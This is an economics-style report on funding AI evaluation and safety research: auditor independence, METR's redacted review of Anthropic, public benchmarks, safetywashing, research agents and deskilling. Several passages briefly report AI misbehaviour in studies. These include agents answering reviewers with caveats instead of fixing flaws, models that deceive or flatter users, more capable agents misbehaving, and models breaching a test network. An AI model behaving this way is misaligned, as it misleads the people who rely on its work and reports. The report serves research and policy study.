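|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fix 50 software problems | $4–$1,600 |
| GAIA | General tasks for an assistant | $8–$2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | Enter 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproduce the results of 20 research papers | about $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine tests, for nine models | about $40,000 |

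The ranges are wide because the price depends on the model and on the software that turns it into an agent. Paying more doesn't reliably buy a better result. On one test of web browsing, an agent that cost $1,577 to run completed 40% of the tasks, and another that cost $171 completed 42%.

One run is also weak evidence of an agent's reliability. On the customer-service test, an agent's success rate can fall from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when it must succeed eight times in a row. Running the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. Testing on a sample of tasks saves less with agents than with chatbots, and the best method so far cuts the cost of testing agents by a factor of only 2 to 3.5.

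A leading AI company could easily spend $320,000 on one comparison, but few university groups or newspapers could. Developers, who have the most to gain from good scores, are therefore best able to afford reliable results. Hugging Face also points out that developers, academics, auditors and journalists often pay separately for nearly the same run. If four of them each buy a $9,500 PaperBench run, they spend $38,000. Repeating the test has some value as a check, but most of them could use the first buyer's results if that buyer published the full records.

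Hugging Face hosts a shared collection of such records, so it has an interest in recommending one. The economic point still holds, because test results are non-rival and a funder who paid once and published everything would serve all four users. An ordinary research grant could cover the cost.

### Who pays the auditor

Evaluators need independence as well as money. Companies in many industries choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. Economists have run a large experiment to test what happens when this arrangement changes.

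The Indian state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting factories to have a yearly audit. Each factory used to hire its own auditor, who visited three times and reported the pollution levels to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found strong signs that many auditors made up their readings. Factories paid about $480 for an audit, well below the estimated cost of measuring pollution properly. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for one important air pollutant, but independent engineers who measured the same chimneys found that 59% did.

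Together with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system for two years:

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the real cost.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

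Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to around 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement is unlikely to have come from better auditors joining the scheme.

The factories' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures the typical spread of the readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

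Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. The parts probably also depend on each other. A fixed fee does little good if the factory can still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for measurements.

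### Outside auditors for AI companies

In September 2026 the White House announced an accord in which AI companies made voluntary safety commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before those standards are final.

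If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's old system. Under that system, an audit firm could inspect the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban firms that filed false reports. These safeguards did not keep auditors honest while nobody repeated their measurements.

Not all of the Gujarat reform would transfer to AI. Random assignment works best with many auditors, and few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models. It would be easier to adopt the practices of paying auditors from a central fund and repeating some of their tests. A second team could rerun a hacking test on the same model, much as the engineers re-measured a chimney. A judgement about whether a company is likely to lose control of its systems would be harder to check, because no measurement can show whether it is right.

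An auditor that takes no money from its client can still depend on it for access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

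Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and to say whether METR's conclusions depended on that material, and it published a table describing what was missing.

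Anthropic's reason is plausible, because details of how to speed up AI research could help competitors build more powerful systems sooner. But the same details are commercially valuable, and readers can't tell which concern led to each deletion. A second evaluator with full access could check, without publishing any secrets, whether the deletions were justified and whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions. This would be like the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

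METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models that existed in July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

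The November work also showed that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the August risk report put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic estimated it at just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, so someone who read only the public version would have thought the company more certain than it was.

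Voluntary access can produce useful information without public money. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But a company can withdraw voluntary access, so even an evaluator that takes no fee has a reason to avoid offending the company if it hopes to return next year. Public funding alone would not remove this pressure, because a publicly funded evaluator still needs either the company's consent or a legal right to access.

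Leicht notes in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that many prominent evaluators share philanthropic funders with organisations that campaign for governments to rely on evaluations, so opponents can portray the campaign as a way of creating work for the evaluators. Leicht also thinks evaluators have an incentive to look for dramatic results, because a finding that a model sometimes deceives its users makes nearly as good a headline if it happens 1% of the time as if it happens 50% of the time.

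Leicht suggests that evaluators become ordinary service companies, and that governments and other bodies with no stake in the industry decide what to commission from them. This would keep private expertise but stop companies from choosing their own evaluators, as the Gujarat experiment did.

### What publicly funded evaluation has achieved

The best economic evidence on a public benchmark comes from search engines. In the early 1990s most researchers tested their search software on small collections of documents, and different groups' results were hard to compare. In 1992 NIST began a yearly contest called the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). It supplied large shared collections, set the search tasks and had people judge which documents were relevant.

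In *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010) estimated that each dollar NIST and its partners spent produced at least $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits for researchers. They also attributed about a third of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009 to the programme.

NIST commissioned the study, and the results depend partly on researchers' own estimates of what they would have done without TREC, which could be generous. On the other hand, the benefits to researchers don't include the time ordinary people saved by finding things faster. Even the lower figure is well above the $1.30 that raising a dollar in taxes might cost the public. But TREC is one successful programme, and nobody has made a comparable estimate for the average public benchmark.

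Public evaluators also test for dangers that a ranking of search engines would not reveal. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published results from testing two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its hardest simulated company network. Both models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded. The median cost of a run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so an attack of this kind may be cheap even when the test is expensive to build.

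The institute ran the test with the models' safeguards off and nobody defending the network. It also disclosed that a setup mistake had given the models extra access at the start. The results supported OpenAI's decision to put both models in its highest category of cyber risk, and the institute will now need a harder test. Confirmation from a public evaluator is useful to people who don't want to take the developer's word for it.

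The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a biology contest, shows how much a well-designed public test can contribute and how easily it can lose its funding. Since 1994 it has tested methods for predicting the shapes of proteins. Every two years, laboratories let the organisers use proteins whose shapes they have worked out but not yet published. Competitors predict the shapes, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured shapes. The proteins are new each time, so nobody can memorise the answers, and everyone can check them after the contest.

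In a 2020 test of how well computer programs predict protein structures, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements. Biologists could believe the result because people outside DeepMind had set the test and marked the answers. Two of the system's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

In August 2025 *Science* reported that CASP was close to ending because its grant from the US National Institutes of Health had run out. The contest had helped establish one of AI's most valuable scientific results, but it had no way to charge the many people who benefited. Companies could have afforded to replace the grant, but the companies with the strongest reason to do so develop the systems that CASP tests.

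## Whether public research money adds to private effort

CASP came close to ending when its grant ran out, which suggests that the grant paid for something nobody else would fund. Other grants pay for work that a company would have done anyway. Additionality is the extent to which public money produces work that nobody would otherwise have done. If a $10 million grant leads a company to cut its own research by $6 million, the grant has added only $4 million of research. Economists call the $6 million cut crowding out. Public money can also increase private spending, because a public laboratory may find something that companies then pay to develop.

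### Grants that arrived by luck

Governments and companies both spend more on fields that look promising, so comparing well-funded fields with badly funded ones would be misleading. The best studies therefore look for public money that a field received more or less by accident.

In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) studied funding differences that arise by chance under the rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Committees of scientists score each application, and each NIH institute funds its applications in order of score until the budget runs out. Applications just above and just below the cut-off are about equally good, so a research area with ten applications near the cut-off can expect five grants. If seven succeed, the area receives two more grants than expected, together worth about $3.2 million at the average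 grant size.

An extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, after allowing for crowding out. Half the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted. Few of the grants led to treatments. Even after twenty years, fewer than 5% had produced research cited by a patent on an approved drug.

The study is useful to a government deciding whether to enlarge a research budget, because it measures the effect of grants that only just qualified for funding. Its measure of success, patents, suits AI less well. Drug companies patent their products, whereas an AI developer might use a published safety method without patenting anything.

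Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, studied US Department of Energy grants to small firms. They compared states that add their own money to these grants with states that don't. The National Academies explain that this comparison guards against the possibility that the department merely picked technologies in which patenting was already under way. For every patent that grant recipients produced, others who benefited from their work produced three more, about 60% of them in the United States. A country that paid for AI safety research might also see much of the benefit go abroad, though it would get some of it back if foreign systems became less likely to harm its citizens.

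Using data on industries in OECD countries and firms in France, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) found in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* that when government-funded research in an industry or firm rose by 10%, privately funded research there rose by 5 to 6%. To avoid confusing cause and effect, they used predicted changes in defence research, which depend more on military needs than on an industry's commercial prospects.

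If the same percentages applied to AI safety, and the rough totals for 2025 were right, a 10% increase in government funding would be about $15 million and would lead companies to spend about $30 million more. That estimate is probably too high, because defence firms do research partly to win contracts from the government that funds it, while a safety grant to a university doesn't offer companies the prospect of a government contract.

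Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, found a weaker effect on private spending. They examined every significant change in the research budgets of five US agencies since the Second World War, looking for those that were hard to foresee and had little to do with the state of the economy. Extra money for civilian research raised private research spending only slightly. Extra money for defence research raised it more at first, but the increase later reversed.

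Fieldhouse and Mertens put the return on government-funded civilian research at 140 to 210%, much higher than the return on public infrastructure, and attribute at least a fifth of business productivity growth since the Second World War to it. They found little evidence that defence research produced any lasting gain within 15 years. One possible reason is that much of it is secret. If so, secrecy would also limit the benefits of an AI safety programme that did not publish its findings.

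The gains from civilian research took 8 to 15 years to become clear, which may be too slow for AI. Productivity figures also leave out the prevention of disasters, which is supposed to be the main benefit of safety research. These studies make it unlikely that public safety grants would merely replace private spending, but they can't show how much safety a dollar would buy.

### Paying more for the same researchers

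A larger research budget can also go to higher salaries. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, points out that most research spending is pay, and that the number of scientists doesn't rise much when pay does. In US wage data, Goolsbee found that government research spending raised scientists' wages significantly, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Conventional estimates of what research funding achieves may therefore be 30 to 50% too high. Firms that receive no public money also have to pay the higher wages, so they can afford less research.

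Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers who earn $200,000 each, all in private jobs, and the government adds $40 million to the $200 million that their employers spend. At the old salary, the money would pay for 200 more researchers. But if the number of researchers rises by only 1% for every 2% rise in pay, salaries go up by about 13% and the field gains 64 researchers, at a cost to the government of $625,000 for each one added. The government employs about 177 researchers, of whom 113 would otherwise have worked for private employers.

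Goolsbee's correction matters more for anyone who judges a safety programme by how much it spends than for studies that measure patents or productivity. A grant that only raised salaries would increase spending but not patents or productivity.

The effect could be large in AI safety, where the supply of experienced people is small. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, write that they have "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". But the Alignment Project, a fund for safety research, has had many more applicants than it could support, so money may also be scarce if enough of them are good. The supply of researchers can also grow over time. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that civilian research money led to more science and engineering doctorates and more working researchers. A programme that grows steadily and trains newcomers should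 therefore push up salaries less than a sudden burst of grants for established experts.

### When safety research speeds up AI

Publicly funded safety research may leave the public in more danger than before if an AI developer uses it to build a more powerful system. In drug research, by contrast, the funder can usually count it as a success when a company builds a drug on publicly funded work.

The best-known case is training from human feedback. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who were concerned about safety developed a version for goals that are hard to write as a formula. A second model learns to predict which of two results people will prefer, and the developer trains the main system to score highly on that model's predictions.

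When developers later used the method to make language models less harmful, the models also became much better at following instructions. In early 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same method. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) attributes this overlap to people's preference for intelligent assistants. Training a system to give answers people like therefore rewards competence as well as good behaviour.

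How much the safety researchers sped up AI depends on when companies would have found the method without them. Instruction-following models were so profitable that companies might have found it soon anyway. If they would have needed another six months, the spillover was a six-month acceleration, not the whole chatbot industry. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the research, so people who agree on the history can still disagree about whether it did more good than harm.

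### Safety tests that mostly measure capability

Ren and colleagues tested a related worry, that improvements in "safety" may just be improvements in general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on its results on twelve general tests, in subjects such as mathematics and reasoning. They then measured how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse. General capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low.

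| What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| Gives answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Shows few American stereotypes | 29% |
| Resists people's attempts to trick it into helping with harm | −31% |
| Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

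Around half of the safety tests largely tracked capability, meaning that more powerful models tended to score higher on them. This doesn't show that safety research makes AI more powerful, but it does mean a developer can present ordinary progress as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They warn that researchers may also describe capability work as safety work to win grants.

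For a funder, safetywashing is largely a problem of additionality. If scores for avoiding misconceptions rise as models become more capable, a grant to raise them may pay for progress that companies were about to make anyway. Safety scores that fall as models become more capable are more helpful, because they point to problems that commercial progress may make worse. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes preliminary evidence of the same pattern in AI agents. In several tests, more capable agents were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own.

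A larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), found similar problems after running 53 models on 56 tests, 39 of them safety tests. Results on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to results on capability tests than to each other. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests were an exception.

In one question from a widely used bias test, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, but it may also be bad at reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on this test was more closely related to performance on reasoning tests than to performance on other bias tests. When companies release a model, the result of this test is often the only bias result they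 report.

The choice of scoring method can also determine whether a test seems to measure safety. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined a test in which models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. The score's correlation with a test of general knowledge was 0.71 when it counted correct answers on both safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when it counted only how often a model recognised safe records. A model that called every record unsafe would have scored higher than five of the 21 real models on the test's headline measure.

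### How a funder could screen applications

A funder can start by asking applicants how closely their measure of success tracks general capability. Checking this takes little work because Desai and colleagues have published their data, so a researcher with a new test can run it on some of the same models and compare the results. The sample still has to be large enough, since Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 when they had tested only nine models, but 0.16 after testing more.

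The funder can then ask for a comparison of a single model with and without the new method. Suppose one method raises the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses from 60% to 80%, and leaves its score on general tests at 70%. Another raises truthfulness from 60% to 70%, but also raises the general score from 70% to 80%. The first looks like a gain in safety, while the second may be mostly a gain in capability. The tests should also include harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything is useless.

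Funders can also check whether a developer would pay for the work. Research that makes models more powerful usually makes them more profitable too, so companies have a strong reason to fund it. Work with a large capability spillover therefore often has low additionality.

These checks can miss a method that leaves today's model no more capable but teaches developers something that helps them build the next one. Blomquist and colleagues had the same concern about research into what goes on inside models. Applicants who know the rules may also choose whichever test makes their work look best, so reviewers should include people who build powerful systems and can recognise a commercially useful idea. A method that passes the checks may still not prevent much harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79% of 210 safety benchmarks reduced safety to a pass rate without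 accounting for how serious each failure was. On such a test, a method that prevented a hundred rude answers could score higher than one that prevented a single set of bomb instructions.

Some spillover from safety research into AI capabilities may be worth accepting. A $10 million project would add about 1% to the roughly $1 billion a year that the world spends on AI safety, but it equals about 0.01% of private American investment in AI in 2024. If its findings were equally useful for safety and capabilities, it would probably advance safety proportionally more. But this argument is risky to rely on, because one good idea, such as training from human feedback, can have effects far out of proportion to its budget.

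### When grants buy computing time

The studies of medicine, energy and defence measured research done by people. AI agents now do part of the work in AI research, so a grant can increasingly buy computing time and model access instead of paying salaries.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if the strong model reached its full ability. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. The Decoder reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it in separate workspaces, with a shared forum and a server that scored their attempts. They reached 0.97 after five more days.

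The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 for each hour an agent worked. At that price, $10 million would buy about 450,000 agent hours. The same money would pay fifty researchers $200,000 each for a year, or about 100,000 hours of work.

Import AI (2026) reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics data but only 0.47 on new coding data, and The Decoder reports that the gains vanished in production. In August 2026, Anthropic described agents that trained models to avoid common failures such as deception and flattery. These agents' methods improved safety scores without reducing capability, outperformed experienced researchers' ideas, and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. However, Anthropic sells the models that did this work, and METR (2026) warns that reports of AI's contributions to research tend to favour successes.

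Agents did much worse when no computer could score their progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days for each, $3,000 to spend on using AI models, and further money for computing. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both attempts, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial data sets and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it.

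Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Newer models may do better, although a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same faults. In another 2026 experiment, on training a small language model in fewer steps, Prime Intellect found that Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than other models, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

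An extra dollar spent on AI agents buys the most where a computer can score the results. Developers can also do this work cheaply with their own models, so public money may add little unless the results would otherwise stay secret or need an independent check. Grants are more likely to add to private effort on questions without a reliable score, such as whether a model is hiding its aims. Research on those questions still depends heavily on people.

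Agents could also change the effect that Goolsbee described. If they take over routine experiments, a bigger budget would not necessarily raise the pay of everyone who can run them. But the people who choose the questions and judge the answers may become more valuable, so their pay could rise faster. Part of each grant would also go to the AI companies whose models the researchers use, including some whose safety claims the researchers are trying to check.

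Judging the results may become the main limit. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each needed days of attention from experts on its exact question. A fund that bought 450,000 hours of work by AI agents could run out of such reviewers long before it ran out of computing time.

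## Whether AI is eroding human skill, and who bears the loss

Most people who judge AI systems' work today learned their trade before those systems existed. Replacing them depends on people still becoming skilled when AI can do the work for them, and on employers still hiring beginners. A decline in either would support public spending only if much of the loss fell on other people, such as employers who later find nobody competent to hire.

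### Doctors who switch the AI off

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths with a camera. In late 2021, four Polish centres began using an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. They used it for only some procedures, so Budzyń and colleagues could compare procedures done without AI in the three months before and after it was introduced. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

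If AI caused the whole drop, doctors missed adenomas in about six more patients out of every hundred. But the patients differed somewhat between the two periods, and the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per procedure hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

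A Norwegian trial has since found no such effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
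| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After adjusting for changes in the mix of patients, their later rate did not differ from their first, although the unadjusted rate was higher. Between the first and last periods, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same.

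Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary, but their trial can't rule out a lasting one, because the margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

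Some loss of unaided skill might be worth accepting if doctors do better with AI than they did alone. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 trials in which doctors using AI found adenomas in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% without it. A hospital that used AI in every procedure could therefore find more adenomas even if its doctors lost some skill, but that loss would matter when the system failed or missed something a practised doctor would have caught. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such trials may also exaggerate the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison groups may already have lost some skill through using it elsewhere.

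Studying experienced doctors also reveals little about how AI affects people who learn with it from the start. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI went on to do better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result.

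### Students who ask for answers

Experiments can separate the effects of AI from those of talent by randomly assigning which students use AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. During mathematics practice, one group used a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and another used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a third group had only traditional resources such as textbooks.

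During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot got grades 48% higher than students without AI, and those with the hint-giving version got grades 127% higher. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot got grades 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The hints largely prevented this harm. Both versions ran on GPT-4, so the damage came from how students used the model.

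Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar pattern among adults solving fraction problems. In their second experiment (final sample 585), everyone did the last three problems without AI. Those who had just been using it solved 71% of these problems, and those who had worked alone throughout solved 77%. Among the AI users, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%.

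This experiment probably measured a drop in effort more than a loss of skill, since people don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes and participants earned the same whether or not they solved the problems. The comparison between hints and answers is weaker than the main result, because participants chose how to use the AI. Those who had access but didn't use it solved 89% of the problems, well above the group that never had access, which suggests that more able or motivated people were less likely to ask for answers.

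Other experiments found that AI helped people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They then immediately took a test without AI. Students who had been allowed to use AI while studying scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

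Part of the first gain may not be real, since the students with AI broke the test's rules more often. Contractor and Reyes estimate that rule-breaking accounts for about a fifth of the gain. Nobody broke the rules in the second test, but the difference there was smaller and could be due to chance. Across 14 other studies they reviewed, AI raised learning by an average of 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a class to ahead of about 58% of it. Many of those studies tested specially designed tutors.

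*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of LearnLM, a model that Google adapted for teaching, with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils who had chatted with LearnLM later solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had chatted with human tutors. Expert tutors checked every message LearnLM drafted and could rewrite it, so the trial tested AI under close supervision. Google, which developed the model, also helped run the trial.

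### Learning more per hour, but studying for fewer hours

Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same amount of time, and students with and without AI used nearly all of it. At home, a student who gets the answer in ten seconds can stop studying. AI could therefore help people learn more from each hour of study and still leave them knowing less, if they study for fewer hours because of it.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics course. The study compares word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require reading and adjusting a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 26.9% in college, 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school. It did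 not detectably change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. Time on word problems also did not fall in supervised placement tests, where students could not easily use AI.

College students' unaided results got worse too. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems, which would lower a 60% success rate to about 53%. The estimate is based on 6,698 answers, and its margin of error runs from almost no change to a 44% fall in the odds. Rismanchian and colleagues couldn't see which students used AI, and most of the research team works for McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS. But unlike short experiments, the records show how students behaved over several years when no researcher was telling them how long to study.

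Cheap access to AI may worsen the loss of skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in a logic-puzzle experiment that people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once the help was removed.

### Programmers learning on the job

Checking AI's work resembles programming more than school mathematics. In an experiment at Anthropic for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. None had used it before. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

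The programmers with AI scored 17% lower and were not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. Finding errors is the skill people most need to supervise AI. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

Recordings of the programmers' screens showed six ways of using the assistant.

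| What the programmer did | Programmers | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

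The programmers who asked only about concepts took 2.5 minutes longer on average than those who delegated everything, and scored 26 percentage points higher. The groups are tiny, though, and better programmers may have been more likely to ask about concepts. If asking about concepts caused the higher scores, an employer could preserve much of the learning with little extra time.

Newer AI agents write whole programs with little human involvement, so users have fewer occasions to ask questions. Shen and Tamkin used a chat assistant based on GPT-4o in their study, and they expect agents to reduce learning more than the assistant did.

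AI may also teach experienced people more than it teaches beginners. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by the economist David Autor and colleagues, in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. This would be bad for a profession that relies on juniors to replace its seniors. However, tests without AI may encourage beginners to practise properly. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site. Practice patterns that suggest AI use were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to teams for elite contests held without AI.

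### Beginners whom nobody hired

People who are never hired can't learn on the job. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, the largest payroll software company in the United States. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 16% relative to less exposed jobs after companies began using generative AI. Employment of experienced workers in the exposed jobs held steady. The losses were concentrated in jobs where AI mostly replaces people's work instead of assisting it.

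The gap has since grown. In their August 2026 revision, which uses data to June, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026) estimated that young workers' employment in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed jobs. They found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

The 19% is relative to the less exposed group, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these jobs have disappeared. Suppose both groups started with 100 workers and the less exposed group grew to 110. A 19% gap would leave about 89 workers in the exposed group, a fall of 11%. If the less exposed group had not grown, the same gap would mean a fall of 19%.

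Two studies of other groups found little or no effect. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard combined surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations with official records of their jobs. Chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours in any of the occupations, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. Average pay and hours would also be a poor measure of any effect on graduates who never got a job in these occupations.

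*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found that unemployment among recent graduates in the United States did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Adding people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one did not change the conclusion.

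This is reassuring about graduates' incomes but less so about skill. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop is employed, but she isn't learning to find errors in code. The payroll study comes closer to measuring whether new people are entering a profession, because it counts young people in particular kinds of work.

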